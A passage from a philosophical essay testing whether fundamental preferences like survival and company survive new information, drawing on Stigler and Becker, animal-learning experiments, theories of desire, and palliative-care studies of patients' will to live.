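So *r* is 0.25. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Since he has a 0.5 chance of getting the placebo, she thinks his chance of recovering without the drug is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. If she was also indifferent about the insurance policy, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. An economist who assumed that it was worth the same either way would have concluded that she was 90% confident he would recover.

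An economist could repeat the procedure with her a year later, using a new trial. If she still thought recovery 10% likely but would now pay more for the insurance, what money was worth to her would have changed. The method assumes that she has no stake in the drug itself, and her bets can't confirm this. If the drug had lasting side effects, she would care which treatment he had taken even after he recovered.

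### Stigler and Becker on constant tastes

Suppose the economist is right that money is worth more to the wife if her husband recovers. Her basic preferences may still be the same whether or not he does. Perhaps she has always wanted good times with him, and money buys more of them when he is well. This is redescription, which restates an apparent difference in what someone wants as a difference in how she can get it.

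Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) applies redescription to almost everything people do. It compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their theory, a household combines the goods it buys with time and skill to produce what it ultimately wants, such as the enjoyment of music, and its preferences among these ends stay fixed. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to practice, since an hour of listening gives a trained listener more enjoyment than it gives a beginner.

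Stigler and Becker treat heroin in a similar way. The user wants euphoria, and each use of the drug reduces how much euphoria he can get from it later. Suppose a dose gives him ten units of euphoria at first and only five a year later. Euphoria now costs twice as much, so he settles for eight units, which take 1.6 doses. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his taste for euphoria has not changed. This happens only if his demand is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back by less than half when the cost doubles. If he had settled for four units, his use would have fallen to 0.8 doses. They conclude that inelastic demand causes addiction, rather than resulting from it as people usually say.

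Fashion seems hard to reconcile with constant tastes, since people no longer buy bustles, the frames that Victorian women wore under the backs of their skirts. Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" argues that people who follow fashion want social distinction, which they get by adopting early what others will soon approve. A bustle provided this in 1885 but would not today. The theory explains why fashions are strongest in things that other people can see and that don't last long. Clothes go in and out of fashion but car pistons do not, and there is more fashion in furniture than in houses.

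Of these examples, fashion is closest to the robustness claim, because a woman who gives up her bustle has changed her belief about what will impress people. The heroin user need not have changed any belief. His body now responds differently to the drug, and he might have predicted this from the start. Stigler and Becker's discussion of advertising also concerns belief. They write that if someone doesn't know whether berries are poisonous, the berries are not food. An advertiser can increase demand for a product by persuading people, truthfully or not, that it will give them more of what they already want.

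### The triviality objection

Any apparent change in preference can be redescribed as a change in belief if we describe the person's ends generally enough. Suppose a man spends his twenties at parties and his forties alone with a stamp collection. We can say that he always wanted pleasant evenings and found a better way to have them. If he then gives away the stamps and takes up fasting, we can say that he always wanted a meaningful life. If he gives up fasting too, we can say that he always wanted to do as he pleased. When his ends are described this generally, nothing he does could count as evidence that they have changed, so the claim that they have stayed the same doesn't help us predict what he will do next.

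Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis "trivial", though they mean that it only tells economists to apply ordinary economic reasoning as widely as they can. They offer it as a research strategy and want readers to judge it by its results. In 1976 the editor of the journal that published the paper complained to them that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to yield refutable hypotheses. This was a little harsh, since they predict that pistons will not become fashionable, and that could turn out to be false. But the prediction follows from their account of what fashion is for, not from the constancy of tastes. An economist who thought that the desire for distinction faded with age would make the same prediction.

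Another difficulty for the robustness claim is that it names particular preferences as fundamental, including the preference for company. Suppose a woman who used to seek company now avoids it. A defender of the claim might say that she always wanted peace of mind and has discovered that solitude provides it. The defender can then still say that fundamental preferences persist, but not that the preference for company is one of them, because she sought company only as a means to peace of mind. The same problem arises if the defender redescribes a changed attitude to survival or injury in this way.

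A common reply to the triviality objection is that preferences are real mental states. Many economists have treated talk of preferences as shorthand for patterns of choice. If they are right, two descriptions that fit all of a person's choices are equally correct. But if a preference is a brain state that causes her choices, a description can fit all of them and still be false, because she may lack the preference it attributes to her.

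Physical changes can also be evidence that a preference has changed. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, on which all wanting depends, so it would be surprising if heavy use never altered what people want for its own sake. The same goes for brain damage, pregnancy and growing up. Anyone who attributes their effects to changes in cost or belief should explain how such large physical changes leave basic preferences untouched, and Stigler and Becker don't attempt this.

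The reply also depends partly on whether a description is believable as an account of someone's mind. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List point out that if we treat every change of preference as learning, we have to credit people with beliefs and preferences about many more finely distinguished alternatives. If the changes are learning, they must also follow the rules for learning from evidence. A ten-year-old girl might rate coffee at 10 out of 100 and be sure that at thirty, like every adult she knows, she will rate it at 70. If the later rating were just a better-informed estimate of how good coffee is, she should adopt it now, just as someone who is sure what tomorrow's test will show should already believe it. She doesn't, and nobody would call her irrational. A defender of constant tastes can answer that coffee as a child tastes it and coffee as an adult tastes it are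 different things, and that she has always preferred the second. But then she must have had a preference about a taste she has never experienced and perhaps can't imagine.

I think the reply defeats the strongest version of the objection, on which there is no fact about whether a preference has changed.

Plausibility is a weak guide to which description is true, since a real mind may be more complicated than the simplest theory of it. Better evidence comes from changing either what a creature wants or what it believes, leaving the other alone, and seeing how the creature behaves.

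### Changing what a rat wants or what it expects

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. It may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it, or it may have acquired a tendency to press whenever it sees the lever. Bennett observes in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991) that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. An experimenter can't ask the rat what it would do in other situations, but can control what happens to it.

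In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a food unattractive without giving the animal any new experience with the lever that produced it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They then made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, so that the experimental group came to dislike the food it had earned by pressing and the control group came to dislike the free food.

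Both groups then had access to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food.

The test had to leave out the food because, if pellets had still arrived, the experimental rats could have learned afresh that pressing led to something nasty. Without pellets, they had to rely on what they had learned before the food became unpleasant. The control rats had been ill too, so the difference can't be explained by illness making rats less active. Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, using later tests in which the rats again got food, either by pressing or without having to press.

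The rats had learned which food the lever produced, and they used this knowledge when the food lost its appeal. They kept their expectation about the lever after losing their desire for the food, which is the opposite of what the robustness claim would lead us to expect. But this is not a counterexample, because a liking for one kind of pellet may not be a basic preference. A defender can say that the rats wanted nourishment without sickness all along, and learned that these pellets were a bad way to get it.

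Contingency degradation works the other way round, making pressing pointless while leaving the food as attractive as ever. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then introduces the same 5% chance in seconds when it doesn't press. A press is still followed by a pellet as often as before, but the rat would get just as many pellets by sitting still. Rats in this situation press less.

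Rats given free food might press a lever less because they are busy eating or no longer hungry. To deal with this, Balleine and Dickinson (1998) taught rats two actions, each of which earned a different food, and then gave them one of the foods free. Being busy or full should have reduced both actions equally, but the rats cut back more on the action that had earned the free food. They might also have grown tired of that food, which an experimenter can check by offering them both foods and measuring how much of each they eat.

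Offering free food can also help explain why a rat whose history we don't know has stopped pressing the lever. If it refuses the pellets from a bowl, it has probably lost its desire for them. If it eats them eagerly, it more likely no longer expects the lever to produce them.

### What the two tests can establish

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend their 1990 rule that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action depends on both in a rational way. The action should change when the outcome loses its value, which is evidence of a desire, and when the action stops affecting the outcome, which is evidence of a belief about what the action does.

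Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails to achieve its apparent goal. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved away when they approached it and towards them when they walked away. The chicks kept running at the bowl. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might still have believed that approaching led to food, since they reached it about 30% of the time.

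Heyes and Dickinson answer with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. The experimenters then made pecking at the signal cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the signal led to food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it made the pigeon start pecking again. The signal apparently attracted the bird because it was paired with food, whatever the bird expected pecking to do.

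A failed test is less informative than a passed one. Heyes and Dickinson accept that if an action does not change, either it does not depend on a belief and a desire or the experimenter has failed to change the belief or desire. For example, earlier experiments by Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst affects what they work for, provided that they have already tried the rewards, sugar water and dry pellets, while thirsty. If rats without that experience do not change their behaviour, a researcher cannot conclude that they are not acting on desires, because thirst may not yet have made them want the sugar water more than the pellets.

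Habit can also make a preference seem to persist after it has gone. Adams (1982) let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others 500, then gave them an aversion to the pellets. When he tested them without food, the rats with less training pressed less, but those with more training kept pressing out of habit. Someone judging by behaviour alone would have wrongly concluded that these heavily trained rats still wanted the pellets. A person who still walks to the kitchen for a cigarette a month after losing all desire to smoke would mislead an observer in the same way.

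### Hunger, salt and the state of the body

Rats also need experience of a food in states other than thirst. Balleine (1992) trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never had before, then made them hungry and tested them with the lever delivering no food. They pressed no more than rats that were still full, unless Balleine had let them eat the food while hungry before the test. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed the corresponding result for rats that went from hungry to full. These rats kept pressing at the same rate unless they had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach.

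Psychologists call this incentive learning. A rat apparently has to learn how good a food is in a given state before that value can guide its efforts to get the food. The desire for a particular food therefore looks rather like a belief, since it depends on experience and can be out of date. This also fits the claim that basic preferences are more robust than beliefs about how to satisfy them, because we can say that hungry rats always want to relieve their hunger and have to learn which foods will do it.

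Salt doesn't fit this pattern so neatly. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed rats one lever that signalled a squirt of sugar water into the mouth and another that signalled a squirt of water more than twice as salty as the sea. The rats did not have to press either lever to get the liquid. They approached the sugar lever and shrank from the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time and showed them the levers again without any liquid. The rats went straight to the salt lever and sniffed and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever.

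These rats had learned that the lever signalled a disgusting liquid, and nothing had taught them that salt would now taste better or be good for them. This result differs from Balleine's partly because the rats were reacting to a signal, as the pigeon did, rather than choosing an action for its outcome. A change in the body may alter the appeal of a signal at once, while an action such as lever pressing changes only after the animal has tried the outcome. Rats may also have an inborn response to salt that they lack for an unfamiliar food.

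A derived preference needs a belief to connect it with a more basic one, and these rats had no opportunity to learn that salt would restore their sodium. Their attraction to salt is therefore hard to explain as a means of satisfying a constant preference for a healthy sodium level. If it counts as a preference at all, it seems to be a fundamental one that appeared overnight without any relevant information. The alternative is to credit the rats with one lasting preference that depends on their state, for salt when they are short of sodium and against very salty water when they are not. This is more informative than saying that the rats want whatever they want, because it predicts that the attraction will disappear when their sodium returns to normal.

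Living conditions can also reverse an animal's choices. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, describes research from the 1960s in which laboratory rats worked hard to get opioids. Later studies found that rats in roomier, more complex housing with other rats avoided the same drugs. Sugar water also fails to motivate pigs and horses in poor conditions, although most animals seem to find it rewarding. If the isolated rats wanted opioids only as relief from a miserable life, the want was derived and should fade soon after they move to better housing. If their upbringing instead gave them a lasting taste for the drug itself, they should keep seeking it in the new housing, even after they have tried it there and found that they no longer need the relief.

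## Whether learning facts can change what someone wants for its own sake

Step (3) in the argument for the robustness claim was that information changes only derived preferences. Whether this is true depends on what we mean by "fundamental" and on whether facts can change what people want other than by removing a supporting belief.

### Binmore's definition and Bradley's objection

Ken Binmore calls a preference intrinsic only if nothing we could learn would change it. He also thinks a rational person's preferences, beliefs and views about what is feasible should not influence one another, which he calls the Aesop principle. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, so what he can get has affected what he believes.

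If "fundamental" means "intrinsic" in Binmore's sense, step (3) is true by definition. But step (4), that the preferences for survival, bodily integrity and social interaction are fundamental, becomes much harder to defend, because someone would have to show that no discovery could end a person's wish for company.

The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that we have basic preferences that don't depend on beliefs. He observes that most of us want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if it would make other people envious enough to kill us. He thinks that even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs.

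These examples are less damaging to Binmore's definition than they look. A woman who learns that someone has poisoned the chocolate ice cream will choose strawberry, but she still prefers the taste of chocolate. Similarly, she can prefer wealth to poverty when nothing else differs and still give her money away to escape murderers. The more serious problem with the definition is that "nothing we could learn" includes news so shocking that it changes a person's character, and it is hard to name a preference that no such news could change.

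On the weaker definition used so far, a preference is fundamental if it does not rest on another preference together with a belief. In everyday life, people seem to reach such preferences quickly when asked to justify what they want. For example, a man prefers the smell of old books to any perfume. He may know that this is because he spent a happy childhood reading second-hand novels, but that doesn't justify his preference, and he has no further reason to give.

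If preferences instead support one another in a web, we can still ask whether a change in the web began with a belief or a desire, so the dispute about step (3) would continue in slightly different terms.

### News as a reason and news as a cause

Suppose a man who has always enjoyed parties and long dinners for their own sake gets a letter saying that someone he loved has died. He then turns down every invitation and doesn't miss the company. On the weaker definition, his preference for company was fundamental, and he lost it because he learned of the death.

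A defender of step (3) might say that the man went to parties only to see the person who died. That may be true of some mourners, but suppose this man had enjoyed parties just as much when she stayed at home. The defender might then say that grief has suppressed his liking for company without removing it. We don't lose our preferences when we fall asleep, and perhaps we don't always lose them when we grieve. This is plausible if he is back at parties by the spring, but much less so if he lives alone and contented for another thirty years.

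The letter may have changed what he wanted without giving him a reason to want something different. Suppose another man is eating oysters when his bank phones to say that his business has failed, and he can never face oysters again. The news caused his aversion, but it isn't evidence that anything is wrong with oysters. Similarly, the death of one person doesn't show that everyone else's company is worth less.

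One way to distinguish a reason from a mere cause is to correct the information and see whether the preference changes back. The woman who preferred the left-hand lottery ticket stopped preferring it as soon as her informant admitted misreading the number. If the bank phones back to apologise for mixing up two accounts, the second man may still feel sick at the sight of an oyster. If the letter turns out to have been about a stranger with the same name, the first man will be overjoyed, but after a year of solitude he may not want his old social life back.

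If cases like his occur, step (3) is false as stated. A defender can instead make the weaker claim that information gives people a *reason* to revise only their derived preferences, and accept that it sometimes changes fundamental ones without giving a reason to change them.

### Sinhababu on reasoning and desire

Sinhababu argues for something close to this narrower claim in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009). In his view, reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises of that reasoning. If a woman wants to get to the station and believes that the number 12 bus goes there, she can reason her way to wanting to catch the bus. The belief about the bus could not have produced this desire by itself. Sinhababu presents this as a fact about human psychology rather than a necessary truth, so a single clear counterexample would refute it.

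The philosopher Stephen Darwall described a case in which learning facts seems to change what someone wants for its own sake. Roberta, who has had a sheltered upbringing, sees a film about the hardships of textile workers, is shocked, and forms a desire to help them. She doesn't seem to have had any earlier desire that helping them would serve. Sinhababu (2018) replies in *Précis of Humean Nature* that her shock is evidence that she did. Desires affect feelings and attention as well as actions. Hungry people are pleased to hear that dinner is ready, and they notice food that others overlook. If Roberta had not already been averse to suffering, learning about it would not have upset her.

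This is a good reply, but the film might have created the aversion and the distress together. Roberta's reactions to suffering before she saw the film would be better evidence. If she cried as a child when she saw an injured dog, she probably already had the aversion. If nobody's suffering had ever bothered her, it would be much harder to believe that she did.

Sinhababu's claim covers only reasoning, so it is consistent with the case of the letter. He also accepts that information can affect desires through the imagination. He retells Hume's story about the Athenian commander Themistocles, who had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians let him explain it only to Aristides, whose judgement they trusted. Aristides told them it would be very advantageous but unjust, and they voted unanimously against it. Hume thought they might have voted differently if they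 had pictured the burning ships instead of hearing only the abstract word "advantageous". Sinhababu agrees that vivid images strengthen a desire, at least for a time. A fuller description might therefore have changed the vote even if the Athenians had learned nothing new about whether the plan would work.

### Desires in the reward system

A second argument for a version of step (3) comes from neuroscience. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, identify intrinsic desires with states of the brain's reward system, which also drives a kind of unconscious learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that the system continually predicts how much reward is coming and compares that with how much arrives. The stored value of a thing rises if it turns out more rewarding than predicted and falls if it turns out less so.

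In a simple version of this process, the stored value moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward received:

new value = old value + fraction × (reward received − old value)

Suppose the fraction is one fifth, and a man starts eating a new dish that has a stored value of 0 but gives him a reward of 10 each time. Its stored value will be 2 after the first meal, 3.6 after the second and about 8.9 after the tenth. If he eats it once a week, he will acquire the taste over a couple of months. Even an excellent argument that the dish is delicious would be a poor substitute for eating it.

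If learning of this kind forms intrinsic desires, those desires should usually change slowly and through experience rather than argument, though there may be exceptions. The salt-deprived rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment were drawn to the salt lever at once, without having tasted salt while deprived. But a change in their bodies caused this, not new information about salt.

Addiction seems to show how little facts can do against a strong desire. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *In Praise of Desire* explains that the desire for an ordinary food levels off when it matches the satisfaction the food gives. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing. Addicts keep taking a drug although they know it will give them little pleasure and may ruin their lives. Arpaly and Schroeder deny that addicts' intrinsic desire for the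 drug is as strong as their behaviour suggests. They attribute some of the behaviour to habit and some of the craving to the reward system's exaggerated predictions. The reviewer replies that cravings are just what unsatisfied strong desires produce. Whichever is right, knowing about the harm doesn't remove whatever drives the addict, although that drive was itself learned by taking the drug.

Pober describes Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Either the first bite gave her a new intrinsic desire or it showed her something about the desires she already had. On the review's reading, Arpaly and Schroeder hold that we form an intrinsic desire for a new food when we find it rewarding. But Pober reads them as saying that what we desire is whatever our reward system treats as a reward when we get it,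 which suggests that Marge wanted frog legs all along without knowing it. Pober himself identifies desires with the system's predictions of reward, which the first bite could change. On his theory, ordinary experience changes intrinsic desires all the time.

### Dewey and Millgram on revising ends

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey argues that people work out what they want while they work out how to get it, and revise the two together, rather than settling their ends first and then looking for means. He illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with some pigs inside, and the owners touch the carcasses, lick their fingers and love the taste. From then on, they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey finds this absurd because no sensible person values an end without considering what it takes to achieve it.

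But the owners could learn what a house costs without liking pork any less. They would stop burning houses because they want somewhere to live more than they want pork. In the same way, the patient with the infected limb chose amputation but still wanted to keep the limb.

Dewey's view is more convincing about ends that take years to achieve. Suppose a girl wants to be a concert pianist for its own sake, not for the money or the applause. By thirty she has learned that the life involves six hours of practice a day and frequent travel, and she would rather teach. These facts about the means are partly facts about the end, because practising and travelling are most of what being a concert pianist is. Friendship is similar, because the visits and favours that keep a friendship going are also much of what it consists of. Survival seems different, because a man can find out that his heart pills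 are useless without learning anything about what it is like to be alive.

Elijah Millgram goes further in *Practical Induction* (1997), arguing that we learn what matters from experience, much as we learn what is true. Enjoyment and interest are evidence that something is worth pursuing, and boredom is evidence that it isn't. If we could reason only about how to achieve the ends we already had, we would do badly in circumstances those ends didn't suit.

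Suppose a widower joins a choir because his doctor says singing will help his breathing. After a few months he cares about the choir itself, and would stay even if his lungs were perfect. A critic of Millgram can say that he always wanted to enjoy himself and has found a new way to do it. But he also goes to rehearsals he expects to be tedious, because he doesn't want to let the altos down. The critic could explain this with a still more general end, but, as with Stigler and Becker's constant tastes, we can't predict what he will do next from an end that general.

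A better reply is that the rehearsals made him care about the choir without giving him evidence that it was worth caring about. Millgram can answer that people make and correct mistakes about what matters to them. A man may join a choir enthusiastically and realise by Easter that he only liked the novelty. If he can be wrong about whether the choir matters to him, his experience seems to be evidence of something, but he may be learning either whether choirs are worth caring about or only whether he is someone who will keep caring about one.

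Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, makes a similar argument from novelty. People have limited minds and can't foresee every situation, so they sometimes have to form values about things they have never thought of. Ammann distinguishes between replacing a value, adding one and refining one. For example, someone may add compassion to the courage she already values, or extend her idea of honesty from not telling lies to not misleading people. The argument from novelty gives good reason to think that people add values. The widower, for example, gained an interest in choral singing and still wanted to breathe. Experience threatens the robustness claim only if it removes or weakens an old end, and novelty alone doesn't show that it does.

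### Scanlon on desires and reasons

T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) challenges the idea that information can give us reasons to change our derived preferences but not our basic ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Scanlon holds that the desires that move us to act are judgements about what we have reason to do. He also describes a second kind of desire, in which a person's attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to favour something. If wanting something involves seeing reasons for it, someone who discovers that those reasons are bad should stop wanting it, even if she wanted it for its own sake.

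Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, which Pober describes, shows the appeal of Scanlon's account. Radioman turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. He has an urge, but it would be odd to say that he wants the radios to be on. On Scanlon's account, this is because he sees no reason to turn them on.

The account also fits what happens when people discover a betrayal. Suppose that for twenty years a man has valued a friend's company for its own sake. He then learns that the friend has been informing on him to the secret police the whole time. He no longer wants to see the friend, and this time the information seems to be a reason for the change and not just a shock. If it turned out that the informer was someone else, he would want his friend back.

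A defender of step (3) can reply with a distinction from Arpaly and Schroeder. They distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it as an instance of something else one wants, and call the second a realizer desire. Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who wants his partner to smile because her smile would be a sign of her approval. The betrayed man may have wanted this friend's company as an instance of real friendship, and he has learned that it wasn't one. He still wants friends, so only a derived preference has changed.

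Scanlon's account is harder to apply to animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that rats seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, but don't seem to think of anything as good. It raises this as a problem for theories that tie desire to goodness, and the problem looks just as serious for Scanlon's theory, which ties desire to reasons. If rats can want company without seeing a reason for it, perhaps people can too. Some of a person's wish for company might then survive any argument that she has no reason to want it.

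*Desire's Own Reasons* proposes a less demanding standard. It argues that intrinsic desires should be judged by whether getting the thing would satisfy the person, as beliefs are judged by whether they are true. Someone can get exactly the ice cream he wanted, which satisfies his desire, and still be disappointed. If this happens every time, he has a reason to stop wanting that ice cream. One could object that he must then want it only as a means to feeling satisfied. The comparison with belief suggests a reply, since evidence gives us reasons to change our beliefs even if we don't hold them as a means to having true ones. Satisfaction might likewise be a standard for desires without being a further thing we desire.

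A person who learns that something will not satisfy her may have a reason to revise a fundamental preference for it. A lifelong party-goer who notices that she comes home miserable every time would then have a reason to want parties less. Sinhababu could instead say that she is averse to misery and reasons from that aversion. Both explanations predict that she will start staying at home, so it is hard to see what observation would decide between them.

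The impossibility of an end may also be a reason to give it up. Jian (2021) argues that followers of Hume can't consistently reject desires based on misinformation while denying that any rational principle governs what we desire. In Jian's view, they already rely on a principle of feasibility. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to shake a novelist's hand, not knowing that the novelist died last year. When he finds out, he may still wish he could, but it would be strange for him to go on wanting to in the same way. Survival, an unharmed body and company are rarely impossible, although someone dying of an incurable disease might have to accept that survival is.

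### Paul on transformative experience

Some experiences seem to change people's ends on a larger scale. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes between learning what something is like and becoming a different sort of person. Tasting durian fruit teaches someone what it tastes like but leaves her otherwise the same. Having a child may both teach her what parenthood is like and change the sort of person she is. A woman who loves her work and her quiet evenings can read about parenthood and still not know what it will be like for her. Once she has a daughter, she may care more about her than about anything she cared about before.

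The birth gave her knowledge she couldn't have got from books, but it doesn't follow that this knowledge changed what she wanted for its own sake. Pregnancy, hormones and months of broken sleep also affect what people want. Fathers and adoptive parents often change in the same way, so childbirth can't be the whole explanation, but living with a child involves much more than learning facts about one.

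It is also unclear how many of her old preferences she has lost. She may give up her quiet evenings and still like them when a grandparent takes the baby. But some parents stop caring about the careers they once loved. When that happens, Paul's example is a counterexample to the idea that experience leaves old ends in place, whether or not we call the change learning.

People sometimes try to change what they want for its own sake. Agnes Callard, whose account Ammann summarises, describes people who aspire to value something they can't yet fully appreciate. Someone might, for example, go to expensive restaurants hoping to develop a taste for fine cooking. Sinhababu's principle can accommodate this, because a desire to become a person who appreciates fine cooking is among the premises. But the diner may end up with a new fundamental preference. Once he loves the food for its own sake, he might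 forget that he ever set out to acquire the taste.

Ammann suggests that a change of values is genuine only if it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a powerful state can keep the peace. Ammann takes this as evidence that the child's later values were not there from the start. But the child could equally have the same basic preference in both cases and different beliefs about how to satisfy it. Beliefs can also develop differently depending on the evidence someone encounters, so Ammann's condition doesn't distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs.

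### Brandt's test and Gibbard's objection

If facts can change our ends, we might use them to find out which ends are worth keeping. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a way to do this, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process.

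Brandt thought that people acquire many desires by association and can lose them in a similar way. Suppose a man has been afraid of dogs since one bit him when he was three. Every time he meets a dog, he reminds himself that very few bite and pictures the friendly ones he has known. If his fear disappears, it was irrational by Brandt's test. Brandt also thought that being deprived of something early in life can make people want it too much. A woman who was lonely as a child might be unable to bear a single evening alone. If she reflected on how many friends she now has, she might stop needing constant company but still enjoy it.

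Brandt's test would be pointless if information could not change fundamental preferences, because every one of them would pass. He thought that facts could change a desire through repetition, without an argument, much as a smell can put someone off a food.

Allan Gibbard objected in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that thinking vividly about facts can remove desires that there is nothing wrong with. If someone dwelt on true facts about what is going on inside the bodies of the people around him, his disgust might spoil his pleasure in their company. By Brandt's test, his desire for company would then be irrational, but it seems more sensible to say that he should think about something else when he is with them.

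Brandt required a fact to affect a desire through its content, and not merely because thinking about it is unpleasant or tedious. If a man recited the multiplication tables for five minutes whenever he thought of having a martini, he might come to want martinis less, but the tables are not relevant information about martinis. Brandt's condition doesn't rule out Gibbard's example, because the man at dinner is disgusted by the content of what he is thinking, which is about the people whose company he enjoys.

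Repetition might also help Brandt. A medical student who can't face dinner with her friends after her first dissection may enjoy eating with them by the end of term. If the disgust wears off, the desire for company passes the test. But some people are more squeamish than others, and it would be odd if how quickly someone got used to thinking about intestines determined whether his wish for company was rational.

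Sinhababu's point about vivid images adds to the difficulty. He says that if someone who wants to marry sees an unhappy couple, the sight may strengthen her aversion to quarrels more than her desire for the good things in marriage. Seeing a happy couple might have the opposite effect. She may have known about both couples before she saw either. Her desires afterwards depend partly on which facts she pictures most clearly, and Brandt's instruction to picture all of them as vividly as possible doesn't specify how long to spend on each.

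Gibbard's example shows that true information can undermine a fundamental social preference even if the preference doesn't rest on a mistake. The man at dinner didn't need to believe that people were hollow to enjoy their company, and he probably knew what was inside them all along. If he loses that enjoyment, it doesn't follow that he had wanted company as a means to something else, or that he was wrong to want it. Nor would surviving Brandt's procedure show that his preference was likely to last. Hardly anyone goes through that procedure, but most people lose someone they love, and that could change how much they want company.

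### What is left of step (3)

The original step (3) is false if letters, children and dissecting rooms can change what people want for its own sake, and it is hard to believe they never do. The narrower claim, that information gives people *reasons* to revise only derived preferences, may also be false. If *Desire's Own Reasons* or Millgram is right, finding out that something doesn't satisfy us or bores us is a reason to stop wanting it, even if we wanted it for its own sake.

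A weaker claim still holds. Learning that a means works or fails does not by itself give anyone a reason to change what she wants for its own sake, provided that she can still get it some other way and the means is not part of the end. A lonely man who finds out that his club has closed has a reason to look for another club, but no reason to want company less. This explains how beliefs about means can change repeatedly while an end stays the same. It doesn't guarantee that the end will stay the same, because the man may stop wanting company after a third club closes, whether or not he has a reason to.

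## Survival

Premise (4) of the argument is that survival is one of the fundamental preferences, and step (5) is that this preference lasts. Most people want to live throughout most of their lives, so the preference looks persistent. But derived preferences can also last for decades, and "wanting to live" can mean several things.

A man may want to be alive whatever his life contains. He may instead want to stay alive because he wants his garden and his grandchildren and can't have them otherwise. Or he may only want to avoid particular dangers. He can step back from a cliff edge because the drop frightens him, without having any view about how long he would like to live.

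Suppose a dying woman can either die tonight or have ten years of dreamless sleep and then die. If she wants life itself, she should choose the sleep. Some people would, perhaps because they think all human life is sacred, but many would be indifferent. They want the things life contains, and they want to survive in order to have them.

Surveys can also measure some of these attitudes separately. In *Social Support and Commitment to Life and Living*, Carmel, O'Rourke and colleagues (2023) used separate scales for will to live, fear of death and fear of dying in three annual interviews with 824 Israelis aged 75 or over. A woman who dreads suffering at the end of her life scores high on fear of dying, though she may not mind being dead. According to earlier research they cite, people fear the suffering of a final illness more than death.

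### Will to live among dying patients

Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day throughout their hospital stay. Patients marked each rating on a 100-millimetre line from no will to live to complete will to live. Of the 585 patients who entered palliative care during the study, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to.

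The median change between two ratings was under 10 millimetres, whether they were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But the largest change for each patient averaged 33.1 millimetres over 12 hours, 35.8 over 24 hours, 48.8 over a week and 68.0 over 30 days.

These figures are compatible. A patient who stayed for 22 days, the average, could give 44 ratings and therefore show 43 changes, each over 12 hours. One terrible night would set his maximum but hardly affect his median. Only patients who stayed for at least 30 days could contribute to the last figure. Chochinov and colleagues concluded that the will to live fluctuates substantially, but their results fit equally well with a will to live that is usually steady and occasionally changes sharply. Such changes matter a great deal to a doctor whose patient asks for help to die, but whether the wish to live returns matters more for the robustness claim.

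The main predictors of a patient's rating were depression, anxiety, breathlessness and sense of well-being. In a commentary on the study, also called *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), Carver notes that anxiety and depression mattered more at first and breathlessness more as death approached. Chochinov, Hack and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Will to Live in Patients Nearing Death*, found that among 189 patients with end-stage cancer, hopelessness, loss of dignity and the sense of being a burden mattered more than physical distress. Hopelessness is partly a belief, since a hopeless patient expects nothing good to happen, but breathlessness is not. The argument for the robustness claim depends on the premise that causes other than information seldom remove a basic preference, and these patients had several such causes at once.

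According to Psychiatric News, Chochinov and his colleague Douglas Tataryn later grouped the Canadian patients by the course of their will to live over their whole stay. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* for 107 patients in Portugal and Spain, who rated their will to live once a day for 30 days.

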